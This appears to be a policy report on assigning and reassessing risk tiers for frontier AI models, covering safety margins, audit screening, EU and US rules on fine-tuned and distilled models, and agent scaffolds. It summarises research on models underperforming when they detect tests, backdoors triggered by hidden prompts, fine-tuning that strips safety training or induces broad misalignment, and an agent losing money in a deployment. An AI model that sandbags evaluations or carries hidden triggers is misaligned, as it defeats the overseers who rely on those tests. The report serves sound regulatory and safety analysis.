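Developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of small models, to predict how a larger one will perform. These work best for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, but can also work for particular skills. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. But the report also says that larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or its outcome, and that GPT-4 reversed this trend.

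Loss is of little use for choosing a tier, because nobody knows at what loss a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. To forecast that skill, a developer would need a test that smaller models can already partly pass, and would need to know which score means real danger.

Trends in general ability are easier to measure, but they can change abruptly. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the top score in June 2024, at 130. Extending the 6-point trend from there would have given a top score of about 142 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. OpenAI had released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and top scores have since risen by about 14 points a year.

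The faster trend has also recently proved too low. Extending it from Fable 5 gives about 168 for 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that day, scored 174. At the trend's 14 points a year, that score came about five months early. Bogaart and her colleagues caution that this is one data point, and single scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 ran from about 159 to 166, or nearly half a year's progress.

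A general score is also a poor guide to particular skills. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two in the title had the highest index scores, yet none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Someone who relied on the index might have overestimated how well these models do office work, and could also underestimate a model that has mediocre general scores but is unusually good at biology.

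Forecasts that extended the index trends were too low both times, by about 20 points for June 2026 and 6 points for November. A regulator who had set tiers from those forecasts would have put the leading models in too low a tier.

### Anthropic's sixfold safety margin

A developer that can't predict exactly when a dangerous ability will appear can still try to stop well short of it. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous amount.

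Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, and the tests should give a warning at 10 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it reaches 10 units and finds nothing. The next test, after a fourfold increase, comes just before 40 units and gives the warning. Effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous, which gives the testers time to finish their work. If Anthropic tested only after every eightfold increase, the model could go from just under 10 units to almost 80 between tests, passing 60 on the way.

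The arithmetic works only if the alarm goes off at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic planned to use tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended computers. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would set off the alarm. Anthropic chose half as a cautious threshold to create the margin. But nobody had shown that a model at this threshold would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. To show this, a researcher would have to know how the pass rate rises with compute and what pass rate a dangerous model achieves, and there was no dangerous model to measure.

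In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. It could not confidently predict a margin with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

Anthropic's revised policy dropped the numerical buffer. Staff would instead informally forecast how much a model's results might improve with more training and better techniques. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer", though it still called such predictions an aspirational goal.

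This change was honest, since a margin that nobody can measure gives false assurance, but it left outsiders with less to check. An assessor could have asked Anthropic to demonstrate its sixfold margin and reported that the company couldn't, whereas almost any informal forecast would satisfy the new rule. Anthropic still kept a discretionary margin for models just below a threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

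Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice face the same difficulty, because the Code requires a safety margin and they have no better science for measuring one.

### Assuming the higher tier

A developer can avoid estimating the margin by treating the model as dangerous until it has good evidence otherwise. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model counted as past a threshold unless the company could show that it was sufficiently far below. To do so, staff had to:

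- explain the most likely and serious ways someone could do harm with the model
- run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- show that testers with realistic resources could not draw those skills out, using versions of the model without safety training that might hide them
- forecast whether the results would improve before the next full assessment.

As a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. The two models scored nearly the same on Epoch AI's measure of general ability, with 143.0 for Opus 4 and 141.8 for Sonnet 3.7 and overlapping error ranges. A regulator who assigned tiers by general score would have had little reason to put them in different tiers.

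The extra safeguards included more than 100 security controls and filters that screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters used moderately more computing power and could occasionally block legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This matters because a company will be more willing to accept a cautious tier if the tier can be lifted when better evidence arrives.

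Anthropic still had to test Opus 4 before releasing it, to rule out a need for stronger protection than ASL-3. A developer that assumes a higher tier must then show that its model doesn't belong in the next tier up, unless it has assumed the highest tier.

A provisional tier can also last a long time. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence of high risk either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because developers have stronger models by the time such long studies finish. Anthropic kept its safeguards in place but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

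Claude Opus 4.6 raised a similar problem with a different threshold, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. For any model that crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case explaining the main risks from misaligned goals and how it had reduced them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, scoring too high for them to show how much further its abilities went. Anthropic therefore had to rely mainly on its survey of 16 staff.

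Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for the higher tier, but still did much of the analysis that tier would have required. It published a sabotage risk report, which put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". This is a sensible compromise when the burden of the analysis is far smaller than the harm from the error it might prevent.

Anthropic promised the report before it knew how capable Opus 4.6 would be. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing one for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It is much easier to tell whether a model clearly exceeds an earlier one than whether it could replace a researcher. On the Epoch index, Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 and Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, and their 90% ranges do not overlap. An assessment rule could likewise require a deep assessment whenever a model is clearly more capable than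 the last one deeply assessed.

Applying the cautious approach strictly to external assessment would mean a deep audit of every frontier model. A regulator might be able to afford that for a handful of models, but with 30 or more it would probably run short of qualified auditors as well as money.

### A light screen, then a deep audit

The regulator could instead screen every model lightly and reserve deep audits for those that raised concerns. Anthropic's first policy allowed this kind of escalation. For example, staff could give a model a simple multiple-choice test and run a more thorough evaluation only if it scored well. By 2025, the company used its preliminary assessment more narrowly, to decide whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. If it wasn't, the policy required no further testing.

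An invented example shows what a regulator might save and what it might miss. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A screen costs $300,000 and a deep audit costs $1 million, the low ends of the estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits. The screen catches 7 of the 10 dangerous models and also flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The regulator orders deep audits of all 16 flagged models, and for simplicity these audits never make a mistake. The total cost is:

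100 × $300,000 + 16 × $1 million = $46 million

Auditing all 100 models would cost $100 million and find all 10 dangerous ones. Screening therefore saves $54 million but misses three, so full auditing would cost an extra $18 million for each additional dangerous model it found.

Whether to spend that money depends on how much harm a missed model might do. American state laws count $1 billion of damage in a single incident as catastrophic. The $18 million would be worth spending if a missed model had more than a 1.8% chance of causing that much damage and an audit would have prevented it.

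The screen clears 84 models, of which 3 are dangerous. A cleared model therefore has a 3.6% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the screen. Passing the screen is useful evidence, but it is not enough to call a model safe.

The results change with the screen's sensitivity, meaning the share of dangerous models it catches, and with the number of harmless models it flags:

| Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Deep audits | Total cost | Dangerous models missed |
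|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 14 | $44 million | 5 |
| 7 | 9 | 16 | $46 million | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | $48 million | 1 |
| 9 | 30 | 39 | $69 million | 1 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | $110 million | 0 |

A screen that caught nine dangerous models instead of seven, with the same number of false alarms, would add only $2 million to the cost. But without a better test, a regulator can usually catch more dangerous models only by acting on weaker evidence, which also flags more harmless ones. Once the screen flags 70 models, it saves nothing, because the screens cost $30 million and the audits another $70 million.

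Anthropic's quick biology tests may already have this problem. Anthropic's models pass most of them, so a regulator that used similar tests as a screen might flag every new frontier model. The regulator would then spend $130 million to reach the same result as auditing every model for $100 million.

A screen can also miss abilities because the tester never reaches them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes how safety filters interfered with outside tests of Claude Fable 5. When a filter flagged a prompt, evaluators using the API got a refusal. They could retry the prompt on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or count the task as a failure. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general intelligence index.

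Those evaluators were measuring general performance. Someone screening for dangerous abilities with the same access would probably get many more refusals, because the filters target dangerous subjects. A low score might then show only that the filters worked, and would be little evidence of what someone who stole the model's weights could do with it. Even a light screen therefore needs a version of the model without the filters, which an AAL-1 auditor would get.

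The model itself may also underperform if it recognises a test. Anthropic's July 2026 policy refers to a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If some models do this, the three of the ten dangerous models that the screen misses in the example could be the ones best at deception. Missing them would then be worse than missing three at random.

The example also assumes that the screen's sensitivity is known. A real regulator would see 7 dangerous models among the 16 it audited, but would not know whether the screen had missed 3 others or 30. To find out, it would have to audit some of the models that the screen had cleared. Ten such audits, chosen at random, would cost another $10 million and have about a 32% chance of including at least one of the three. That is a low chance for a single year, but the regulator would learn more about the screen's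 errors with each year's audits. Developers would also know that a poor test score did not guarantee that a model would avoid deeper scrutiny.

### When to reassess the tier

A model's first tier will sometimes be wrong, and even a correct one may become outdated. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

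At past rates of progress, the fourfold increase and the six-month interval would have come round at about the same speed. Anthropic's estimates for 2018 to 2024 were that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and that more efficient algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold. Multiplied together, they give almost 11.8-fold growth in effective compute a year. The time needed for a fourfold increase would then be:

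ln 4 / ln 11.8 ≈ 0.56 years

That is a little under seven months. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after the initial training run were equivalent to a further threefold increase each year. It used elapsed time to account for these improvements because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely.

A calendar trigger is simple to enforce, but it lets models change more between assessments when progress speeds up. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, scores would rise 7 points in six months. Fable 5.2 scored more than 11 points above Fable 5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. Epoch AI changed its scoring method in the meantime, but Bogaart and colleagues report that this moved the scores of stronger models by only about one point on average.

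A compute trigger works better for sudden jumps, provided that effective compute can be measured accurately. Anthropic called how to measure it an open research question. A regulator would do well to use both triggers and act on whichever came first, as Anthropic did.

Developers also need to decide in advance what they will do if a reassessment shows that a model may belong in a higher tier. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would pause training and investigate if a test produced a warning sign and the next level's protections weren't ready. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. An external scheme would need similar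 rules, including on how soon the deeper assessment must start and whether the company can keep using the model in the meantime.

A model's tier should also be able to fall. Anthropic's first policy allowed a model to return from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber threats improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available. The policy excluded information available from other companies' language models, because counting it could start a race to the bottom. A regulator could adopt the same restriction, so that one company's careless release would not reduce the scrutiny of other companies' models.

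Anthropic's current policy no longer has the fourfold and six-month triggers. Between its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Covering internal models is an improvement, but "significantly" is much harder for outsiders to check than "fourfold" was, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

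The policy leaves less room for judgement where it requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to include any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An assessor could check whether a model meets this condition from records of how staff use it, without first establishing everything it can do.

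## What a fine-tuned or distilled model inherits

The reassessment triggers in Anthropic's policies cover changes Anthropic makes to its own models. Other companies also fine-tune and distil models, and someone must then decide how much of the original model's assessment still applies. Software engineers face a similar decision whenever they reuse a program.

### How engineers treat reused software

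Verifiers who grade a reused program for its new use, as IEEE 1012 requires, may find that the documents they need for the compulsory tasks are missing. In an advisory annex, IEEE lists substitutes in order of preference:

1. different tests that meet the same criteria, such as running the finished program on a wide range of inputs
2. other records, such as the program's operating history or earlier verification results
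3. reverse engineering
4. a prototype or an earlier system to compare the program with
5. a combination of circumstantial evidence, including engineering judgement and interviews with the original developers.

IEEE warns that verifiers who rely on earlier results without knowing the conditions behind them may wrongly conclude that a program suits its new system. If the verifiers can't check the program as thoroughly as its integrity level requires, the project may still use it but must record the remaining risk and plan for it.

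The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives a procedure for reusing aircraft software approved under older versions of DO-178C. The applicant looks for safety problems in the software's service history and checks that its old level is high enough for the new installation. For example, software approved at level 2 under DO-178A can do a job that now needs level B, C or D, but not one that needs level A. If the software passes both checks and nobody modifies it, the original approval can stand.

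If somebody modifies the software, the applicant does a change impact analysis to find what the change affects and which checks to repeat. Under the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), this analysis covers the parts a change affects as well as the parts engineers edited. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much checking it needs. For example, raising the limit on MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees could have been a change to a single number in the code.

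Car engineers also use parts whose makers didn't know which vehicle they would go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes how customers will use it, including the integrity level and timing it will need, and tests it under those assumptions. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier then gives the car company a safety manual on how to install, configure and test the part. The chip maker Microchip says in *Abbreviations and Definitions* that the company that builds the chip into a system is responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption.

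In all three fields, old evidence counts only to the extent that someone has analysed the change and the new use and found that the evidence still applies. Reusing evidence can save a lot of work. According to the FAA's *AC 20-148* (2004), accepting a reusable component for a second project will probably take less effort than the first time, provided everyone involved agrees that the component is reusable.

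### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the company becomes the provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

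Suppose the base model has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The line is then:

6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 2 × 10²⁵ operations

A modifier who keeps the model's size unchanged would have to train it on another 6.7 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A fine-tune of 10²² operations, or about 3.3 billion tokens, uses 1/2,000 of that compute.

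A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold must notify the European Commission and take on the duties of a systemic-risk provider, but it needs to document only its own modification and the data it used. A company whose modification stays below the threshold normally has no provider duties for the model. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall into this second group.

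The guidelines also set a fallback threshold for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original compute and can't estimate it. If the base is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³. In the example, a modifier that could not know or estimate the base model's compute would face a threshold one-sixth of the one that applies when the figure is known. This is cautious, but it makes the modifier's duties depend on what the base developer has disclosed.

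The European Commission gives two main reasons for the rule. It expects a modification this large to change the model's systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It also prefers a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would apply to people who modified large models but not to people who made the same change to small ones.

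The second reason is fair to modifiers, but the one-third threshold rises as base models grow. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, it would be about 3.3 × 10²⁶. A company could add 10²⁶ operations of its own, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and remain below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since the one-third criterion is only indicative. The Commission also says it may revise its approach as the technology evolves.

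The rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. When a provider modifies its own model, the Commission treats it as the same model, and the provider must keep assessing the model's systemic risks for as long as it is in use. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the Commission considers case by case which of them has modified it, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

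### Distillation under the EU's counting rules

A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so under the guidelines the compute used to produce those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. The compute used to train a distilled model's parent doesn't count, even though the distilled model may have gained most of its capabilities from the parent's outputs.

The developer does have to count the work of generating synthetic training data, unless the data is public. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts all 100. Suppose another company uses the 500-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion tokens of private text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total is:

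- writing the text: 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴
- training the small model: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²³

The sum is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold, so the law doesn't presume that the new model has systemic risk. It is still a general-purpose model with its own provider. If the company had released the text publicly, only the 3.6 × 10²³ operations would count. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk, but it would first have to know about the model.

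There is a case for leaving out the parent's compute when a company distils only the parent's skill at summarising documents, since the result should not be treated like a frontier model. But the same rule would also leave out the parent's compute when a company distils the parent's knowledge of virology.

### Derivatives under state law

California and New York use the same wording to count compute. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore can't avoid the 10²⁶ threshold by splitting its training into stages.

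The definition of a frontier developer is narrower than that of a frontier model. It covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. If one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and another fine-tunes it with 10²², the result is still a frontier model. But on a plain reading, the second company isn't a frontier developer, because it has used only a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it would not have to publish even the basic facts about its version.

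For a base model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the EU threshold for someone who modifies it would be 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the American threshold would be 10²⁶. For base models above 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold is the lower of the two, because only the EU's rises with the size of the base.

The original developer must also report on substantially modified versions that it releases. Each large developer decides which modifications are substantial and explains in its safety framework how it decides, so two companies could make the same change with only one of them reporting it.

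The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the computing for its final training run cost more than $5 million. But the duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause would therefore mainly have covered large companies' own smaller models, and a start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have had no duties.

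The amended version (New York State Senate, 2026) omits that clause, and California's law doesn't mention distillation either. The parent model's compute probably doesn't count in either state, because a developer who distills a model trains a new one and need not modify the parent. The original New York bill also required developers to describe how they tested whether people could modify a model, or use it to create another frontier model, in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law doesn't specifically require companies to cover this.

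California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. Legislators also acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

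A company that becomes the provider of a derivative model may still qualify for the Code of Practice's exemption from external evaluation. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, the company must compare its model with a "safe reference model" for each systemic risk.

A model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or has passed a full risk assessment that the company reported to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but assumes this for someone else's model only if the company has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

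The new model then has to pass three tests:

- The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk has increased.

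The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete all the work it skipped, including any external evaluation.

This resembles a change impact analysis more than the one-third rule does, because the company has to consider what changed and how it could cause harm. It also avoids repeating a month of outside testing for every minor update. But the company makes the comparison itself, and a reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an external evaluation.

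Small gains can also add up, because Appendix 2 doesn't rule out using an exempted model as the reference for the next one. If each of five successive versions scored a point higher than the last and the company considered every gain immaterial, the fifth would be five points above the original reference. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each version with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

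The six-month period is also generous. A company might lose its reference model because someone discovered that the model was dangerous, which would be a reason to examine the newer one immediately. Appendix 2 doesn't require the company to withdraw or restrict the newer model in the meantime, though the company still has a general duty to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks.

### How much a small fine-tune can change

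All of these compute rules depend on the idea that a small modification makes a small difference to risk. Several experiments contradict it.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed much of its safety training. The paper also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards, though to a lesser extent. A company that fine-tuned a model for customer service might therefore make it less safe without knowing.

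Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

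If each example was about 500 tokens long, the same training on the 500-billion-parameter model would take roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. The one-third threshold is more than two million times higher. A modifier who used so little compute would have no provider duties, and nobody would have to examine the new model.

The Code's three tests would do better, but they could still miss these changes. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily raise its benchmark scores. The third test covers changes in behaviour and safeguards, but only those the company knows about. The change in GPT-4o surprised the people who caused it, and a company that didn't look for such a change could truthfully say it knew of none.

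Betley and colleagues also trained models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Someone who tested one of these models without the trigger would see nothing wrong. An assessor therefore needs to see a derivative model's training data as well as the finished model.

Not every fine-tune is dangerous. Most people who fine-tune a model probably want it for a routine task, such as sorting invoices. A weak base model also remains fairly weak after someone removes its safeguards, because removing them doesn't add knowledge the model lacked.

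### Worst-case tests before release

A base developer can take advantage of that limit by attacking its own model before releasing the weights. The Code already requires signatories to test safeguards against adversarial pressure, and the European Commission gives fine-tuning attacks as an example.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's open-weight gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

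A study like this can cover thousands of derivatives at once. If skilled staff with plenty of computing power could not make the model dangerous, somebody with a single graphics card probably can't either. An assessor could concentrate on derivatives whose makers had more data, better methods or more computing power than the original testers.

The strength of the evidence depends on that comparison. OpenAI tested two fields, so we can infer little from its results about, for example, a version fine-tuned for manipulation. Better training methods may also appear after the release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. The study is rather like the evidence for a safety element out of context in that it rests on an assumption, here that no later modifier will do better than the developer's own team. The developer should record that assumption and recheck it as methods improve.

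A worst-case study offers much less reassurance about distilled models. A distilled model may be trained on outputs from several parents as well as new data, so a limit on what one parent can learn doesn't necessarily apply to it.

### Who can assess a derivative

Usually neither the base model's developer nor the company that modified it has all the evidence about the derivative. The base developer has the original test results, the training records and perhaps a version without safety training. The modifier knows its own data and what it wanted the model to do. An external assessor who works for only one of them will probably see only that company's evidence.

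EU law entitles companies that build AI systems to some information about the models they use. The European Commission lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements and information about its training data. The list doesn't include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, which a modifier would need for a proper change impact analysis. A base developer has good reason not to give every customer those results, since they may reveal how to misuse the model.

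When customers fine-tune a model through the base developer's online service, the developer is the obvious party to arrange an assessment. It keeps the weights and can see the training data, so it can run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning. An external assessor could work with the developer under the same confidentiality rules as for the original model. For example, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI was able to test the result.

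When the weights are public, the base developer may not know that the derivative exists. The modifier then has to arrange the assessment, and the assessor can use IEEE's substitutes. One is to run the same tests on the original and modified models and investigate every difference. This takes few resources and needs no help from the base developer, but, as IEEE notes for software, it can miss a fault that both versions share.

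A regulator could close part of the gap by requiring base developers to give their test results and a summary of any worst-case study to a qualified assessor, but not to the modifier. The assessor would use them to decide which of the old findings still applied to the modified model. This would work best when the modifier is a company with a product to sell and a reputation to protect. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and posts it anonymously is unlikely to hire an assessor, so the only dependable time to examine that risk is before the base developer releases the weights.

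An assessor should test a distilled model almost from scratch. The assessor can use the parent's test results to decide which dangerous skills to look for, but not to show that the new model lacks them or that any safeguards carried over. A company that distilled a competitor's closed model without permission would also have to admit this before an assessor could ask for the parent's results.

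## What changes when a model becomes an agent system

A company can make a model much more capable by changing the software around it, without training it further. The weights and training compute stay the same, so the EU's one-third rule doesn't cover the change.

### What the same model gains from better software

An agent's control software, also called a scaffold or harness, runs the model in a loop. It gives the model a task, carries out the action specified in the model's output (such as a web search), and returns the result for the model to use in generating its next step.

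Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran the same models with different control software on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. Changing the software shifted Claude Opus's accuracy on one set of harder questions by up to 28 percentage points. On those questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured software, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their software.

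Results on coding tasks fit the prediction better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 33.6% of a set of software issues with one harness and 53.6% with another. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, perhaps partly because they had less room to improve.

Differences this large can decide a model's tier. If a regulator had set the cut-off at solving half of these software issues, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did for its autonomy tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been below it with the first harness and above it with the second.

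Memory can matter even more. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that estimates a battery's properties by running simulations and adjusting its guesses. With the same model, the agent's average error was 3.33% when it had a record of its earlier rounds and 32.94% when it didn't, although the comparison covered only eight cases.

Several copies of a model can also do better than one. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), a small model did the main task while one copy summarised its progress and another corrected its mistakes. This roughly doubled its score to 8.9% on AppWorld, a test of tasks in everyday apps, while a model four times the size scored 7.1%. Both still failed more than nine tasks in ten, so better software doesn't necessarily make a weak model dangerous.

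Some of these gains may come from extra run-time compute. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested four versions of the software around OpenAI's coding agent Codex on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The versions that scored higher also cost more to run. More reasoning could explain the higher scores, but an agent that reaches more levels also runs longer, which raises its cost.

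*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a function of run-time compute instead of as a single score. It warns that an apparent plateau may only reflect a time limit or a cap on the number of turns. An assessor with a small computing budget could mistake a plateau caused by that budget for the limit of the model's abilities.

### What a failure can cost

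Permissions largely determine how much damage an agent's mistakes can do. Suppose a shop's refund agent wrongly approves one in 10,000 refunds. One copy handling 100 refunds a day makes a mistake about every 100 days, while 1,000 copies make about ten a day. Those ten mistakes cost at most €500 if the payment system caps each refund at €50, but could cost €500,000 if the cap is €50,000.

The model is equally reliable in all these cases. In IEEE's terms, adding copies raises the likelihood of a failure, and loosening permissions raises its consequence. The copies are also likely to share weaknesses, so a fake receipt that fools one might fool all 1,000.

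An agent can also behave differently in a new setting. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine, which lost money. A later version with better models and oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The size of the business limited the loss, but an assessor who had watched the agent only at Anthropic would have been too optimistic.

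### Who is responsible for an agent under EU law

The AI Act doesn't define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model gives the law two things to regulate, the model and the system. Suppose one company supplies a model, a second uses it to build a recruitment agent, and a third uses the agent to hire staff:

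| Company | Legal role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the model | Model provider | Give the agent's builder information about the model; assess and reduce systemic risks if the model is in the stricter class |
| Builds the recruitment agent | System provider | Meet the high-risk requirements and complete a conformity assessment |
| Uses the agent to hire | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the agent |

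One company can hold more than one role. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, an employer might take a general office agent whose intended uses exclude recruitment and set it up to rank job applicants.

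Companies that supply tools and components for high-risk systems also have some responsibilities, according to the Brussels think tank CERRE in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). CERRE adds that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers usually have the most technical expertise, while system providers and deployers better understand how people will use the agent. A model provider can't fully anticipate risks that arise only with a particular set of tools in a particular workplace, but it is often best placed to fix problems in the model itself, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data.

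### Agents that fall between the two sets of rules

The Act has a gap for coding agents with access to a company's live servers. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, recruitment agents are high-risk but coding agents normally aren't, though they are subject to transparency rules and sometimes to EU cybersecurity law. The builder of an agent that ranks CVs must therefore meet the full high-risk requirements, while the builder of a coding agent that could delete a retailer's customer database may not have to.

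The provider of the coding agent's model must assess systemic risks only if the model is in the systemic-risk class. Even then, nobody has to assess this agent with its access to this company's servers.

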